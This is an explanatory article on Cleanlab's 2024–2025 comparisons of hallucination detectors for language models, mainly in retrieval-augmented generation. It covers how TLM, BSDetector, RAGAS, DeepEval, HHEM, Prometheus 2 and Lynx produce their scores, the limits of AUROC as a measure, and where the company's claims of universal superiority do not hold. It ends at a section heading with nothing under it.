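# Cleanlab's published comparisons of hallucination detectors for language models

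## What Cleanlab tested and how detectors are scored

Hallucination detectors score a language model's responses so that a person or program can catch the ones most likely to be wrong. In 2024 and 2025 Cleanlab, a San Francisco company that started out making software to find errors in datasets, published a series of tests of these detectors. Every test included the company's own detector, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), and Cleanlab reported that TLM did best overall. The best-known tests concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which businesses commonly use to have a language model answer from their own documents.

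A RAG system first searches a store of documents for the passages that seem most relevant to a user's question, such as whether a purchase qualifies for a refund. It then adds those passages, called the context, to the prompt along with the question, and the model writes its response from both. This way, the model doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training.

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system can still get the answer wrong. Goh, Auner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG*, trace the errors to two causes. Sometimes the search fails, or the document store never held the needed fact, and the model answers anyway. For example, a model asked to recommend a product without any product information may name one it remembers from training, possibly a competitor's. In other cases the model has the right passage but misreads it, which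 is more likely when the answer depends on combining several facts. Goh and colleagues study the second kind of failure by taking the retrieved passages as given and testing whether a detector can tell good responses from bad ones.

The detector receives the question, the passages and the response, but no answer key. It returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, with a low score indicating that the response should not be trusted. The operator then decides what to do, such as attaching a warning, passing the question to a human or running a more expensive search.

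### The company and its product

Curtis Northcutt, Jonas Mueller and Anish Athalye, three computer scientists with MIT doctorates, founded Cleanlab in 2021. The company sold TLM, a service that wraps around an existing language model. TLM combines the model's rating of a response, the agreement among repeated answers, and the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

Handshake bought Cleanlab in January 2026. MergerLinks (2026), a database of corporate deals, describes Handshake as a specialist in human data and talent networks for AI and lists no price. In *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) told customers and investors that the team's "singular focus" would now be research at Handshake on data for training frontier models.

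About six weeks before that letter, TLM's code had appeared in the open. Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025), a code repository created on 17 December 2025, carries the Apache-2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the software. Cleanlab's *Quickstart* for this open version asks users for a key from a model provider such as OpenAI or Google, and none from Cleanlab itself, so it does not depend on the company's servers. (Northcutt's letter also promises an Apache-2.0 licence, but for the older package that finds errors in datasets.)

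It is less clear whether the paid hosted service, Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)*, still runs. Northcutt did not mention it. As of August 2026, its documentation had no closure notice and still invited readers to get started. Cleanlab also still offers the client software, which needs a Cleanlab key, with no warning that the service has ended. On GitHub, Cleanlab has archived a demonstration of its wider platform but not this client. This evidence is consistent with either a working service or an abandoned one that has not been taken down.

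### The main comparisons

Four articles make up the core of the series, and Mueller is an author of all four.

On 25 April 2024, Athalye, Mueller and colleagues launched TLM and published test results in *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model*. They had GPT-4 answer trivia questions, grade-school science questions, two sets of arithmetic word problems and a medical diagnosis task. They then compared TLM with two simpler ways of guessing which answers were wrong. One asked the model to rate its own answer, and the other used the probabilities it gave to its words. None of the tasks involved retrieved documents. The article also covers models released after April 2024, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, so Cleanlab must have revised it later.

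Goh, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models in *Automatically detecting LLM hallucinations with models like GPT-4o and Claude* (4 September 2024). They used the same five tasks with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They had to drop the probability method for Claude because Anthropic did not release the probabilities.

A study by Goh, Auner and colleagues, published on 30 September 2024, extended Cleanlab's comparisons to RAG. The competing methods were several scores from RAGAS and two from DeepEval, both open-source evaluation packages that developers already used to check RAG systems, as well as simply asking a model to judge the response. The questions came from four datasets covering company finances, biomedical abstracts, Covid-19 research and reasoning over Wikipedia passages. To keep the comparison fair, the team ran every method on GPT-4o mini, even where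 a tool had a different default.

In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (7 April 2025), Sardana and Mueller tested a different group of competitors, HHEM, Prometheus 2 and Lynx, which their developers had trained to evaluate responses. They kept the four RAG datasets and added two harder ones, FinQA, which contains complex questions about financial reports, and ELI5, which consists of requests for simple explanations of complicated subjects.

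Cleanlab also ran smaller tests. *OpenAI's o1 surpassed using the Trustworthy Language Model* (Zhang and Mueller, 2024) reports scores for o1-preview on three tasks with 261 examples in all. *Automatically Reduce Incorrect LLM Responses across OpenAI's SimpleQA Benchmark via Trustworthiness Scoring* (Goh and Mueller, 2024) uses more than 4,000 short factual questions. Plushcap's *Cleanlab Blog*, an outside index of the company's posts, lists further comparisons on AI agents in September 2025 and on structured outputs in December 2025, and ends with the letter about Handshake.

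### Two meanings of hallucination

In both RAG studies, "hallucination" means any incorrect response. Sardana and Mueller justify this definition by arguing that users want a right answer and have little reason to care what kind of mistake produced a wrong one.

Other researchers define hallucination differently. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) covers benchmarks for factual inaccuracy and for inconsistency with the context the model was given. In the taxonomy of *HalluLens* (2025), factual error and hallucination overlap but are distinct. People who build RAG systems often care most about a narrower property, faithfulness, which means that the retrieved documents support the response. The RAGAS faithfulness score, for instance, is the fraction of claims in a response that the context supports.

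A response can be faithful to the retrieved text and still be wrong. Suppose a shop has cut its return period from 30 days to 14, but the old policy is still in its document store. A customer asks how long she has, the search retrieves the old policy, and the model answers 30 days. The document fully supports that answer, so a faithfulness detector should give it the highest score, but it is a hallucination by Cleanlab's definition. Conversely, a model that ignores an unhelpful passage and answers correctly from memory is unfaithful but right.

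So a ranking by correctness can penalise a detector for missing errors it was not designed to find. How often this matters depends on the data. When the passage contains everything needed for the right answer, most wrong answers will also conflict with the passage or go beyond it, so the two definitions nearly agree. The definitions also overlap somewhat in Cleanlab's labels. In ELI5, as Sardana and Mueller describe it, the responses marked incorrect include some that make claims the retrieved context does not support.

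### AUROC, precision and recall

To act on a detector's scores, an operator has to pick a threshold and flag every response that falls below it. Cleanlab mentions 0.7 as a possible value but advises choosing one for each application, because the general level of the scores differs between applications. Once the threshold is set, two numbers describe how well the flags work:

- Recall is the share of wrong responses that the detector flags.
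- Precision is the share of flagged responses that are in fact wrong.

A higher threshold flags more responses, so recall rises or stays the same. It also flags more correct responses, which usually lowers precision.

Cleanlab's main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of correct responses that the detector flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gets 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

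If three correct responses have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong response. The correct response has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC is a sensible way to compare detectors without arguing about thresholds. But it does not depend on how common errors are, and precision depends on that heavily. If *p* is the share of responses that are wrong, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

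precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Suppose a threshold flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 responses, first when 50% are wrong and then when 5% are.

| | Half wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong responses flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Correct responses flagged | 100 | 190 |
| All flags | 500 | 230 |
| Precision | 80% | about 17% |

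The detector, its threshold and its AUROC are the same in both columns. In the first column, four in five flagged responses contain a real error. In the second, only about one in six does, so a human reviewer might reasonably stop checking the flagged responses.

Even at the same error rate, detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently. For example, a detector that scores 60% of the wrong responses below every correct response, and does no better than chance on the rest, has an AUROC of 0.8. So does a detector that scores 60% of the correct responses above all other responses but cannot separate the remaining correct responses from the wrong ones. If 5% of responses are wrong, the first detector can catch 60% of the errors with no false alarms, while the second's expected precision never exceeds about 12% at any threshold.

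In Cleanlab's articles, "precision/recall" usually refers to AUROC. The article of 4 September 2024 lists precision/recall as one of its two measures, "measured using" the area under the curve. Sardana and Mueller do much the same. Goh, Auner and colleagues write that detectors with higher AUROC will catch errors with greater precision/recall in a production system. That is true if one detector's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere, because it then has fewer false positives, and so better precision, at any given recall. But if the curves cross, the detector with the larger area can be worse at the threshold an operator wants.

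The other measure in the September 2024 article is closer to a practical decision. Goh and colleagues set aside the 20% of responses with the lowest scores, as if for human review, and report the accuracy of the remaining 80%. The result is easy to interpret, but it depends on the quality of the model's answers as well as the detector. If 100 of 1,000 responses are wrong, a perfect detector leaves 800 that are all correct. If 300 are wrong, it can set aside only 200 of them, so 100 errors remain among the 800 and accuracy cannot exceed 87.5%.

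Other research groups often report precision and recall directly, along with their harmonic mean, F1, a kind of average that is high only when both are high. *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of RAG responses with hallucinations marked by people, reports all three for each detection method it covers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also puts them first and leaves AUROC to an appendix. For detectors that produce a graded score, it uses the threshold that gave the best F1. None of the five detectors in that study reached an F1 of 0.7 on RAG errors that models had made naturally.

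Cleanlab's product documentation makes a stronger claim than the articles, that TLM has "3x greater precision" than other detectors in RAG applications. It gives no threshold, recall or error rate for this figure, which can't be calculated from AUROC alone.

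## How each detector produces its score

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) introduced BSDetector, the method TLM builds on. The name refers to "bad and speculative" answers. Most of the detectors Cleanlab compared with TLM work quite differently, and several estimate something other than correctness.

### BSDetector

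BSDetector only sends prompts to a model and reads the replies, so it works with commercial models whose internals are private. Its score combines whether the model gives the same answer when asked the question again and whether it judges the answer correct when asked to check it.

For the first signal, BSDetector samples *k* = 5 further answers to the question. The prompt for these asks for a step-by-step explanation before the answer, and a high temperature setting makes the model's choice of words more random. Each new answer then gets a score for its agreement with the original:

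*o* = 0.8*s* + 0.2*r*

Here *s* is one minus the probability that the two answers contradict each other. A natural language inference model estimates that probability. This classifier, much smaller than a language model, judges whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BSDetector runs the classifier on the pair in both orders and averages the results. The other term, *r*, is 1 if the answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. Chen and Mueller added it because the classifier can be unreliable on single-word answers. The average of the five *o* values is the observed consistency, *O*.

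For the second signal, BSDetector asks the model whether its original answer is correct, with the options "correct", "incorrect" and "I am not sure". It then asks whether the model is really sure and offers the same options. "Correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0, and the average of the two responses is the self-reflection score, *S*. Chen and Mueller chose fixed options because models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 tended to rate every answer above 90.

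The final confidence is

*C* = 0.7*O* + 0.3*S*.

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Three of the five new answers are also Sydney, and two are Canberra. The classifier gives *s* = 0.9 for each match and 0.1 for each contradiction, so the matching answers score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92 and the others score 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The average is *O* = 0.584. If the model answers "correct" to the first follow-up question and "not sure" to the second, *S* = 0.75. The confidence is then 0.7 × 0.584 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.63.

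Chen and Mueller write that the 0.7 weight should be larger the more one trusts the model's self-assessment, but their formula applies it to the consistency score. If the weights were swapped, the Sydney answer would score 0.70.

Each signal can reveal errors that the other misses. A model may give the same nonsensical answer every time, and so appear perfectly consistent, but still rate that answer as incorrect when asked to check it. If the model repeats a wrong answer and also rates it as correct, BSDetector will give that answer high confidence.

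Chen and Mueller tested the method on two OpenAI models, Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using questions without retrieved documents. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo. "Repeated sampling" is a simpler consistency check that omits the step-by-step prompt and the exact-match term.

| Test set | Repeated sampling | Self-reflection | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 |
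| SVAMP (maths) | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 |

BSDetector also came first on all four sets with Text-Davinci-003. These results date from 2023, and OpenAI has long since replaced the models, but the paper's further experiments help explain BSDetector's advantage. Without the step-by-step prompt, AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.951 to 0.837. Increasing the number of samples from five to ten made little difference on three of the sets and added about 0.03 on CSQA. The method of comparing answers also mattered, and BSDetector's was not always the best. On CSQA, a plain measure of word overlap reached 0.857.

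### The Trustworthy Language Model

TLM keeps both of BSDetector's signals and adds what Athalye and colleagues call probabilistic measures, which use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its response. Cleanlab intends the score to reflect correctness. The user doesn't write an evaluation prompt. TLM receives the same prompt as the model that answered the question, including the retrieved passages, so its sampled answers also draw on those passages. A response that departs from the passages will therefore often disagree with the samples.

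In an older tutorial, Cleanlab asks a model how many brothers there are if Bobby has three sisters and each sister has two brothers. The model answered that there was one, Bobby himself. TLM scored this answer 0.54, with the explanation that the model had also produced the contradictory answer "2 brothers".

According to Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM*, TLM uses token probabilities in its score when it generates the response itself, but not when it scores an existing response. The responses in the RAG datasets were already written. If TLM worked the same way at the time of those tests, it scored them mainly on self-reflection and consistency, without using the token probabilities of the original responses.

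The score also depends on which model does the scoring. For example, GPT-4o wrote the FinQA responses, but TLM ran on GPT-4o mini. Its consistency check therefore measured whether GPT-4o mini would give the same answer, which is only indirect evidence about a stronger model's answer. Cleanlab warns that a correct response may get a low score if the model would probably get similar questions wrong. Responses to open-ended requests can also score low because several answers may be acceptable.

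Users choose how much computation to spend through five presets, which Cleanlab defines as follows:

| Preset | Candidate responses | Consistency samples | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | Off |
| Low | 1 | 4 | On |
| Medium (default) | 1 | 8 | On |
| High | 4 | 8 | On |
| Best | 6 | 8 | On |

When TLM is set to generate more than one candidate response, it scores them all and returns the one with the highest trustworthiness score. When the base preset scores an existing response, it uses a form of self-reflection that takes less compute. Cleanlab's older reference page, *Trustworthy Language Model*, written when GPT-3.5 was the default model, has the same numbers. In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana ran every detector at its recommended default settings, so TLM probably used eight consistency samples.

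Cleanlab's guidance conflicts on whether the more expensive presets give better scores. The older tutorial advises against using "high" and "best" for scoring because they improve only the responses. *Advanced Usage*, a later guide, ranks "best" as the most accurate for scoring too. The table supports the older advice, at least for existing responses, since the top three presets take the same number of consistency samples and all use self-reflection.

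The code that Cleanlab released in December 2025 has settings for the number of consistency samples, the number of self-reflection prompts and the temperature of each, plus an option to include a separate evaluation of the prompt in the final score. Cleanlab's *Config*, the reference page for these settings, gives no weights for combining the parts, so there is no reason to assume that BSDetector's 0.7 and 0.3 carried over.

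The released version also compares answers differently from the hosted service, which uses natural language inference by default, as BSDetector did. The released version's general default, according to Cleanlab's *Types*, is a "statement" comparison. For RAG, it uses a measure that Cleanlab describes elsewhere as a way to compare computer code. Someone who runs the released package today may therefore get different scores from those in the 2024 and 2025 tests, even with the same base model.

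### Self-evaluation and token probability

Self-evaluation, or LLM-as-a-judge, takes one request. The model receives the context, the question and the response, with an instruction to rate its confidence that the answer is "good and accurate". It writes a brief explanation and then a score from 1 (no confidence that the answer even addresses the question) to 5 (extreme confidence in its accuracy and relevance). The prompt doesn't instruct the model to check whether the context supports the answer, so the score is a judgement of correctness.

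A model that misread a passage when answering may misread it again when judging. The five-point scale is also a problem, because many responses get the same score. If a judge gives a 5 to every correct response and to 60% of the wrong ones, it ranks the other 40% of wrong responses below the correct ones but ties on the rest. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Goh and colleagues tried finer scales of 1–10 and 1–100 and got worse results.

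The probability baseline needs no extra request at all. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote the response, and averages these over the *n* tokens:

score = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token)

For a response of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average is about −0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.6 per token. (Cleanlab calls this average the perplexity. Strictly, perplexity is the exponential of its negative, but the two put responses in the same order of confidence.)

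Cleanlab uses the average token probability to predict whether a response is correct, but this average directly measures only how predictable the wording was. A correct answer in unusual words can therefore score badly. In a long response, one doubtful figure can also have little effect on the score. For example, if 19 tokens have a probability of almost 1 and the crucial number has 0.3, the geometric mean is still about 0.94.

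### RAGAS

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) proposes scores for evaluating RAG systems without reference answers. The two that matter most in Cleanlab's tests are Faithfulness and Answer Relevancy.

Faithfulness takes two steps. A language model first breaks the response into short statements, using the question to make sense of them. It then checks each statement against the context and decides whether the context supports it. The score is

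*F* = supported statements / all statements.

The faithfulness score that Es and colleagues built for RAGAS is the fraction of a response's statements that are supported, so a response with three supported statements out of four gets 0.75. Because every statement counts equally, a ten-statement response whose only error is the figure the user asked for can still get 0.9. RAGAS can also fail to score very short responses. FinanceBench answers are often a single number, and Goh and colleagues found that RAGAS frequently extracted no statements from them and returned an error.

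Cleanlab also tested RAGAS++, a modified version of RAGAS that adds a full stop to any answer that lacks one and uses GPT-4o mini throughout. It is not clear which model the unmodified version used, because Cleanlab describes the switch to GPT-4o mini as one of the changes in RAGAS++ but also describes GPT-4o mini as the model for every method in the study.

Answer Relevancy works backwards from the response. A language model reads the response and writes *n* questions that it could be answering (three in Cleanlab's test). An embedding model turns these and the original question into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the original question *q* and the generated questions *q*ᵢ:

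*AR* = (1/*n*) × Σ sim(*q*, *q*ᵢ)

*ragR* (2026), which presents a version of these metrics for the programming language R, gives the score's range as −1 to 1, the full range of a cosine.

Es and colleagues state that this score penalises incomplete or redundant answers and ignores factuality. It measures neither correctness nor faithfulness. For example, one FinanceBench question asks for Kraft Heinz's net working capital in 2015. The model will reconstruct much the same question from a full-sentence answer whether the figure in it is right or wrong, so both versions will score well. A bare number gives the model very little information for reconstructing the question, so even a correct one may score badly.

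Es and colleagues checked their metrics against human judgement on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. Faithfulness agreed with the annotators 95% of the time and Answer Relevancy 78%. But the faithfulness test was fairly easy, because it only required choosing between an answer that ChatGPT wrote with access to the passage and one that it wrote without it. Detectors in Cleanlab's tests have to score single responses, including ones that misread the passage in small ways.

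### G-Eval and DeepEval's Hallucination metric

G-Eval, as DeepEval implements it, is a more elaborate form of LLM-as-a-judge. The evaluator describes a quality to assess, a language model turns the description into evaluation steps, and the model then follows those steps to score the response. Goh and colleagues specified factual correctness, so G-Eval had the same aim as TLM in their study. They don't explain its errors, but a likely source is the steps, since a generic list of checks won't help much if the model can't work out the right answer to a hard question.

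The Hallucination metric checks only whether the response contradicts the context. According to HexDocs' *Hallucination Metric*, which documents a port of the metric, a language model compares the whole response with each item of context and decides whether the two agree or conflict. The score rises with the share of context items that the response contradicts, so Goh and colleagues subtracted it from 1 to make low scores indicate a problem, as they do for the other detectors.

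The metric is closer to a test of faithfulness than of correctness, but it is less strict than RAGAS Faithfulness. Because it checks for contradictions, it may miss an invented detail that the passage neither supports nor rules out. The score can also be very coarse, since 0 and 1 are the only possible results if the evaluator supplies the passage as a single item.

As of October 2024, just after Cleanlab published its test, Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, recommended in its documentation that users evaluate hallucination in RAG systems with a different metric, called faithfulness. This metric extracts individual claims from the response, much as RAGAS does. Goh and colleagues did not include it in their test.

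### Trained evaluation models

That leaves the three trained models. Sardana ran each with an input format suited to its training.

HHEM 2.1, from the company Vectara, is a classifier that reads a premise and a hypothesis. In Cleanlab's tests, the premise was the context followed by the question, and the hypothesis was the response. HHEM returns the probability that the response is factually consistent with the context. If the context is "I am in the United States" and the response is "I am in California", the score is only 0.3, because the response may be true but goes beyond what the context establishes. The score therefore measures faithfulness, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also describes HHEM as a faithfulness metric. HHEM does not write out its reasoning, so it may struggle when the right answer is a sum or ratio that is not in the text.

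Prometheus 2 is a language model fine-tuned from Mistral's models on assessments of other models' responses. Sardana used the larger version, 8x7B. The model receives the passage, the question, the response and a rubric that defines each score from 1 to 5, then writes feedback and a whole-number score. It is a general evaluator, so the rubric determines whether it judges correctness or faithfulness.

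The rubric for PubmedQA, the set of biomedical questions, was mainly about faithfulness, meaning how accurately the response reflected the evidence in the passage, without unsupported claims or speculation. Responses also lost points for omitting limitations, using imprecise terms or giving the wrong level of detail. A short answer could therefore lose points even when its conclusion was correct.

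Patronus AI fine-tuned Lynx from Meta's Llama 3, and Sardana used the version with 70 billion parameters. Lynx takes the question, the document and the answer as input, writes out its reasoning and returns PASS or FAIL. Its prompt explicitly defines the task as checking faithfulness, which means that the answer must not contradict the document or add information to it. The 30-day answer about the shop's return period should therefore pass, although it is wrong.

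A PASS or FAIL verdict also gives the operator no threshold to adjust. Used directly as a score, it yields a single point on the ROC curve apart from the two ends, and the AUROC is

(recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

If Lynx fails 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, its AUROC is 0.8. Because Lynx only passes or fails each answer, an operator who wants fewer false alarms can't adjust a threshold, as they could with a graded score such as HHEM's or TLM's.

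## What the comparisons found

TLM came first in nearly every comparison Cleanlab published. Its lead ranged from very large to negligible, and it tied for first with another detector on four of the six RAG datasets in the April 2025 study.

### Questions without documents

Each question in the first two articles' five tasks has a single right answer, so Cleanlab could grade responses without using another language model. In one question, Emil is 19, and when he is 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The problem is to find the father's and brother's combined age now. The model answered 65 instead of 50, and TLM gave that answer a score of 0.123. A correct answer to an easier problem about hash browns got 0.993.

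For the article of 4 September 2024, Goh and colleagues used the same model to answer the questions and to score the answers. These are the AUROC values for GPT-4o:

| Dataset | Token probability | Self-evaluation | TLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.640 | 0.574 | 0.817 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.815 | 0.686 | 0.850 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.788 |
| GSM8k (arithmetic) | 0.424 | 0.504 | 0.659 |
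| Diagnosis (symptoms) | 0.730 | 0.596 | 0.722 |

TLM led by about 0.18 on TriviaQA and SVAMP, but by only 0.035 on ARC. All three methods did worst or nearly worst on GSM8k. Token probability was below chance there, so GPT-4o tended to give its wrong answers higher probabilities than its right ones. TLM did better, but still ranked a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time.

The next table compares TLM's AUROC with that of the better competing method for three other models. The GPT-4 results come from Athalye and colleagues. For Claude 3 Haiku, self-evaluation was the only competing method.

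| Dataset | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.812 / 0.704 | 0.809 / 0.715 | 0.775 / 0.551 |
| ARC | 0.861 / 0.755 | 0.867 / 0.754 | 0.619 / 0.518 |
| SVAMP | 0.973 / 0.943 | 0.933 / 0.863 | 0.855 / 0.512 |
| GSM8k | 0.994 / 0.883 | 0.913 / 0.886 | 0.745 / 0.479 |
| Diagnosis | 0.711 / 0.654 | 0.697 / 0.668 | 0.679 / 0.538 |

TLM wins all 15 of these comparisons. Its biggest leads are with Claude 3 Haiku, but Haiku's self-evaluation was close to random. With GPT-4o mini, TLM's lead falls to less than 0.03 on GSM8k and Diagnosis.

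Token probability beat self-evaluation in 12 of the 15 cases where Cleanlab could test both, even though it needs no extra request to the model. Neither of the later RAG studies includes token probability as a separate method, probably because the ready-made responses in those datasets came without their probabilities.

The GSM8k results need some caution. TLM's AUROC falls from 0.994 with GPT-4 to 0.659 with GPT-4o, and the models' accuracy is also strange. GPT-4 got only 46.5% of these grade-school problems right. GPT-4o also appears to have done worse than Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model. With the answers that scored lowest on self-evaluation removed, accuracy was 74.5% for GPT-4o and 86.8% for Haiku. Self-evaluation was near chance for both models, so removing those answers should have changed accuracy little.

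One possible explanation is that the OpenAI models gave a final number without writing out their working. If TLM's extra samples did include the working, as BSDetector's do, they would have exposed many careless errors. TLM's lead on GSM8k would then be smaller in an application where the model reasons before it answers.

Athalye and colleagues also estimated how much reviewing a team could avoid. With GPT-4 on SVAMP, they found that checking the roughly 20% of answers with the lowest TLM scores would bring the error rate close to zero. To get the same result, a team would have to check nearly 40% of answers with token probability and nearly 90% with self-evaluation. GPT-4 got 9.3% of the SVAMP questions wrong, so even with a perfect detector, a team would have to check about 9% of answers.

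Letting TLM choose among several candidate answers raised GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8k from 46.5% to 55.6%, but the gain on each of the other four datasets was one percentage point or less.

### Exceptions to the claim about all datasets

Goh and colleagues end their 4 September article by writing that TLM detects bad responses with higher precision/recall "across all datasets and LLM models". Their tables contain two exceptions, one for each measure.

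On Diagnosis with GPT-4o, token probability has an AUROC of 0.730 and TLM has 0.722. This gap is small and may well be noise, but it doesn't show that TLM did better. On the article's other measure, accuracy among the 80% of answers with the highest scores, TLM leads on the same task, 75.8% to 74.8%.

The reverse happens on GSM8k with GPT-4o mini. TLM has a higher AUROC than self-evaluation (0.913 against 0.886), but lower accuracy among the most trusted 80% of answers (82.1% against 84.2%). For 1,000 questions, the 800 most trusted answers would include about 143 errors with TLM and about 126 with self-evaluation. A team that could review only the other 200 would have missed fewer errors with self-evaluation, the simpler method.

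These are the only exceptions in the article. On each measure, TLM won 24 of 25 comparisons with a competitor across the three models. This is strong evidence that TLM generally leads on these tasks, at least against these two simple methods, although the claim about every dataset is wrong.

### The RAG study of September 2024

In the first RAG study, Goh and colleagues found that TLM was the most effective detector on all four datasets, while the second-best detector varied by dataset. They present the results as ROC curves and describe the ranking in words.

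On FinanceBench, self-evaluation did better than most of the other methods, which did little better than random guessing. The passages are long plain-text excerpts from financial statements, and the wrong answers often contain an incorrect number. Checking such an answer can take a calculation. Net working capital, for instance, is current assets minus current liabilities, so a detector can't always check it by finding the same figure in the text.

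PubMedQA was easier for methods that compare a response with its source. Its questions come directly from the passages. One example is whether nine months of treatment is enough for a form of intestinal tuberculosis. DeepEval's Hallucination metric, RAGAS Faithfulness and self-evaluation were moderately effective, but less so than TLM. PubMedQA is the only one of the four datasets where Goh and colleagues list the Hallucination metric among the better methods.

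One question in DROP asks how many touchdown runs in a football game measured five yards or less, so the model has to find every touchdown run and check its length. Many detectors performed poorly on DROP. Self-evaluation and the metrics in RAGAS++, Cleanlab's modified version of RAGAS, came closest to TLM.

Most CovidQA questions are about facts that a scientific paper states fairly directly. RAGAS Faithfulness did relatively well on them. Apart from TLM, no other method came close to it, including self-evaluation, the best competitor on FinanceBench.

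A developer choosing among the free alternatives would therefore need to know what kind of questions users would ask. Goh and colleagues concluded that RAGAS Faithfulness was moderately effective for simple, search-like questions but not for complex ones. G-Eval was inconsistent. Although they instructed it to assess factual correctness, they didn't name it among the better methods on any of the four datasets.

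RAGAS Answer Relevancy was mostly ineffective, which surprised Cleanlab because the metric is popular. Cleanlab inferred that modern models usually address the question even when their answer is wrong. It also found a third RAGAS score, Context Utilization, ineffective for detecting hallucinations.

### Missing scores from RAGAS

RAGAS Faithfulness often returned an error instead of a score. The table gives the share of responses for which this happened, before and after Cleanlab's changes.

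| Dataset | RAGAS | RAGAS++ |
|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | 83.5% | 0% |
| DROP | 58.9% | 0.1% |
| CovidQA | 21.2% | 0% |
| PubMedQA | 0.1% | 0% |

The original version of RAGAS failed on 0.7% of responses in RAGTruth, a dataset that Goh and colleagues tested but left out of the ranking. Much of the problem came from how RAGAS splits text into sentences, which is why adding a full stop helped.

A company using the original RAGAS metric on questions like those in FinanceBench would have had a score for only about one answer in six. Goh and colleagues kept the original metric in their results to reflect what a developer might experience. They use a dotted line to mark any method that failed on some examples, but don't explain how they treated the missing scores when calculating AUROC. If they left those examples out, the original metric's curve for FinanceBench describes only the 16.5% of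 answers that it scored.

Comparing RAGAS++ with the original package separates the effect of software errors from the quality of the method. On FinanceBench, RAGAS++ scored every answer but hardly improved detection, so the errors were not the main reason for the poor result. On DROP, punctuation had caused part of the original package's poor performance, and the repaired metrics were among the closest competitors to TLM. Someone who had tested only the original package could have concluded that its approach was useless for DROP.

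### The study of April 2025

Sardana and Mueller compared TLM with LLM-as-a-judge and the three trained models, and ran both TLM and the judge on GPT-4o mini. The table lists the methods they describe as most effective on each dataset, and the next most effective where they rank them.

| Dataset | Most effective | Next |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | TLM and LLM-as-a-judge | – |
| FinanceBench | TLM and LLM-as-a-judge | – |
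| PubMedQA | Prometheus 2 and TLM | – |
| ELI5 | Prometheus 2 and TLM | – |
| CovidQA | TLM | Prometheus 2 and LLM-as-a-judge |
| DROP | TLM | LLM-as-a-judge |

TLM is in the top group on all six datasets but ranks first alone on only two. It may still have had a slightly higher AUROC on some of the other four, where it shares first place. Sardana and Mueller list Prometheus 2 before TLM for both PubMedQA and ELI5 but don't state which scored higher.

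Cleanlab's RAG article of September 2024, which the company must have updated later, summarizes the results less carefully. It cites a study of Lynx, Prometheus 2 and HHEM as finding that TLM has "universally higher precision/recall", which fits CovidQA and DROP better than the four datasets where first place was shared.

The top detectors were also more useful on some datasets than on others. On PubMedQA, Prometheus 2 and TLM caught errors very effectively. On ELI5, the collection of simple explanations, they performed best, but no method had very high precision/recall. The errors in ELI5 include oversimplifications that make an explanation inaccurate, which may be harder to recognise than a wrong number. In the abstract of the study's paper version, Sardana and Mueller report that some approaches "consistently" detect errors with high precision/recall across diverse applications. The ELI5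 result is also an exception to this claim.

Sardana and Mueller suggest that the specially trained models may not have handled FinQA's complex questions as well as GPT-4o mini did. If so, part of TLM's lead over those models comes from its underlying model. LLM-as-a-judge also used GPT-4o mini, so comparing it with TLM better shows what TLM's additional steps contribute. In their written ranking, Sardana and Mueller placed TLM ahead of the judge on DROP and CovidQA. On FinQA and FinanceBench, the additional steps contributed too little for them to do so, even though the judge needs only one request.

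The trained models had mixed results. Prometheus 2 was among the leaders on three datasets if you count its joint second place on CovidQA, but Sardana and Mueller didn't find it very useful on DROP. HHEM was not among the leaders on any dataset, although they had improved its results by giving it the question as well as the passage. They didn't test Lynx on four of the datasets because its developers had used them in training, and it was not among the best on the other two, FinQA and ELI5.

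Some detectors did little better than chance on some datasets. Sardana and Mueller advise readers to consider their own domain when choosing a detector.

### Later tests on structured outputs and agents

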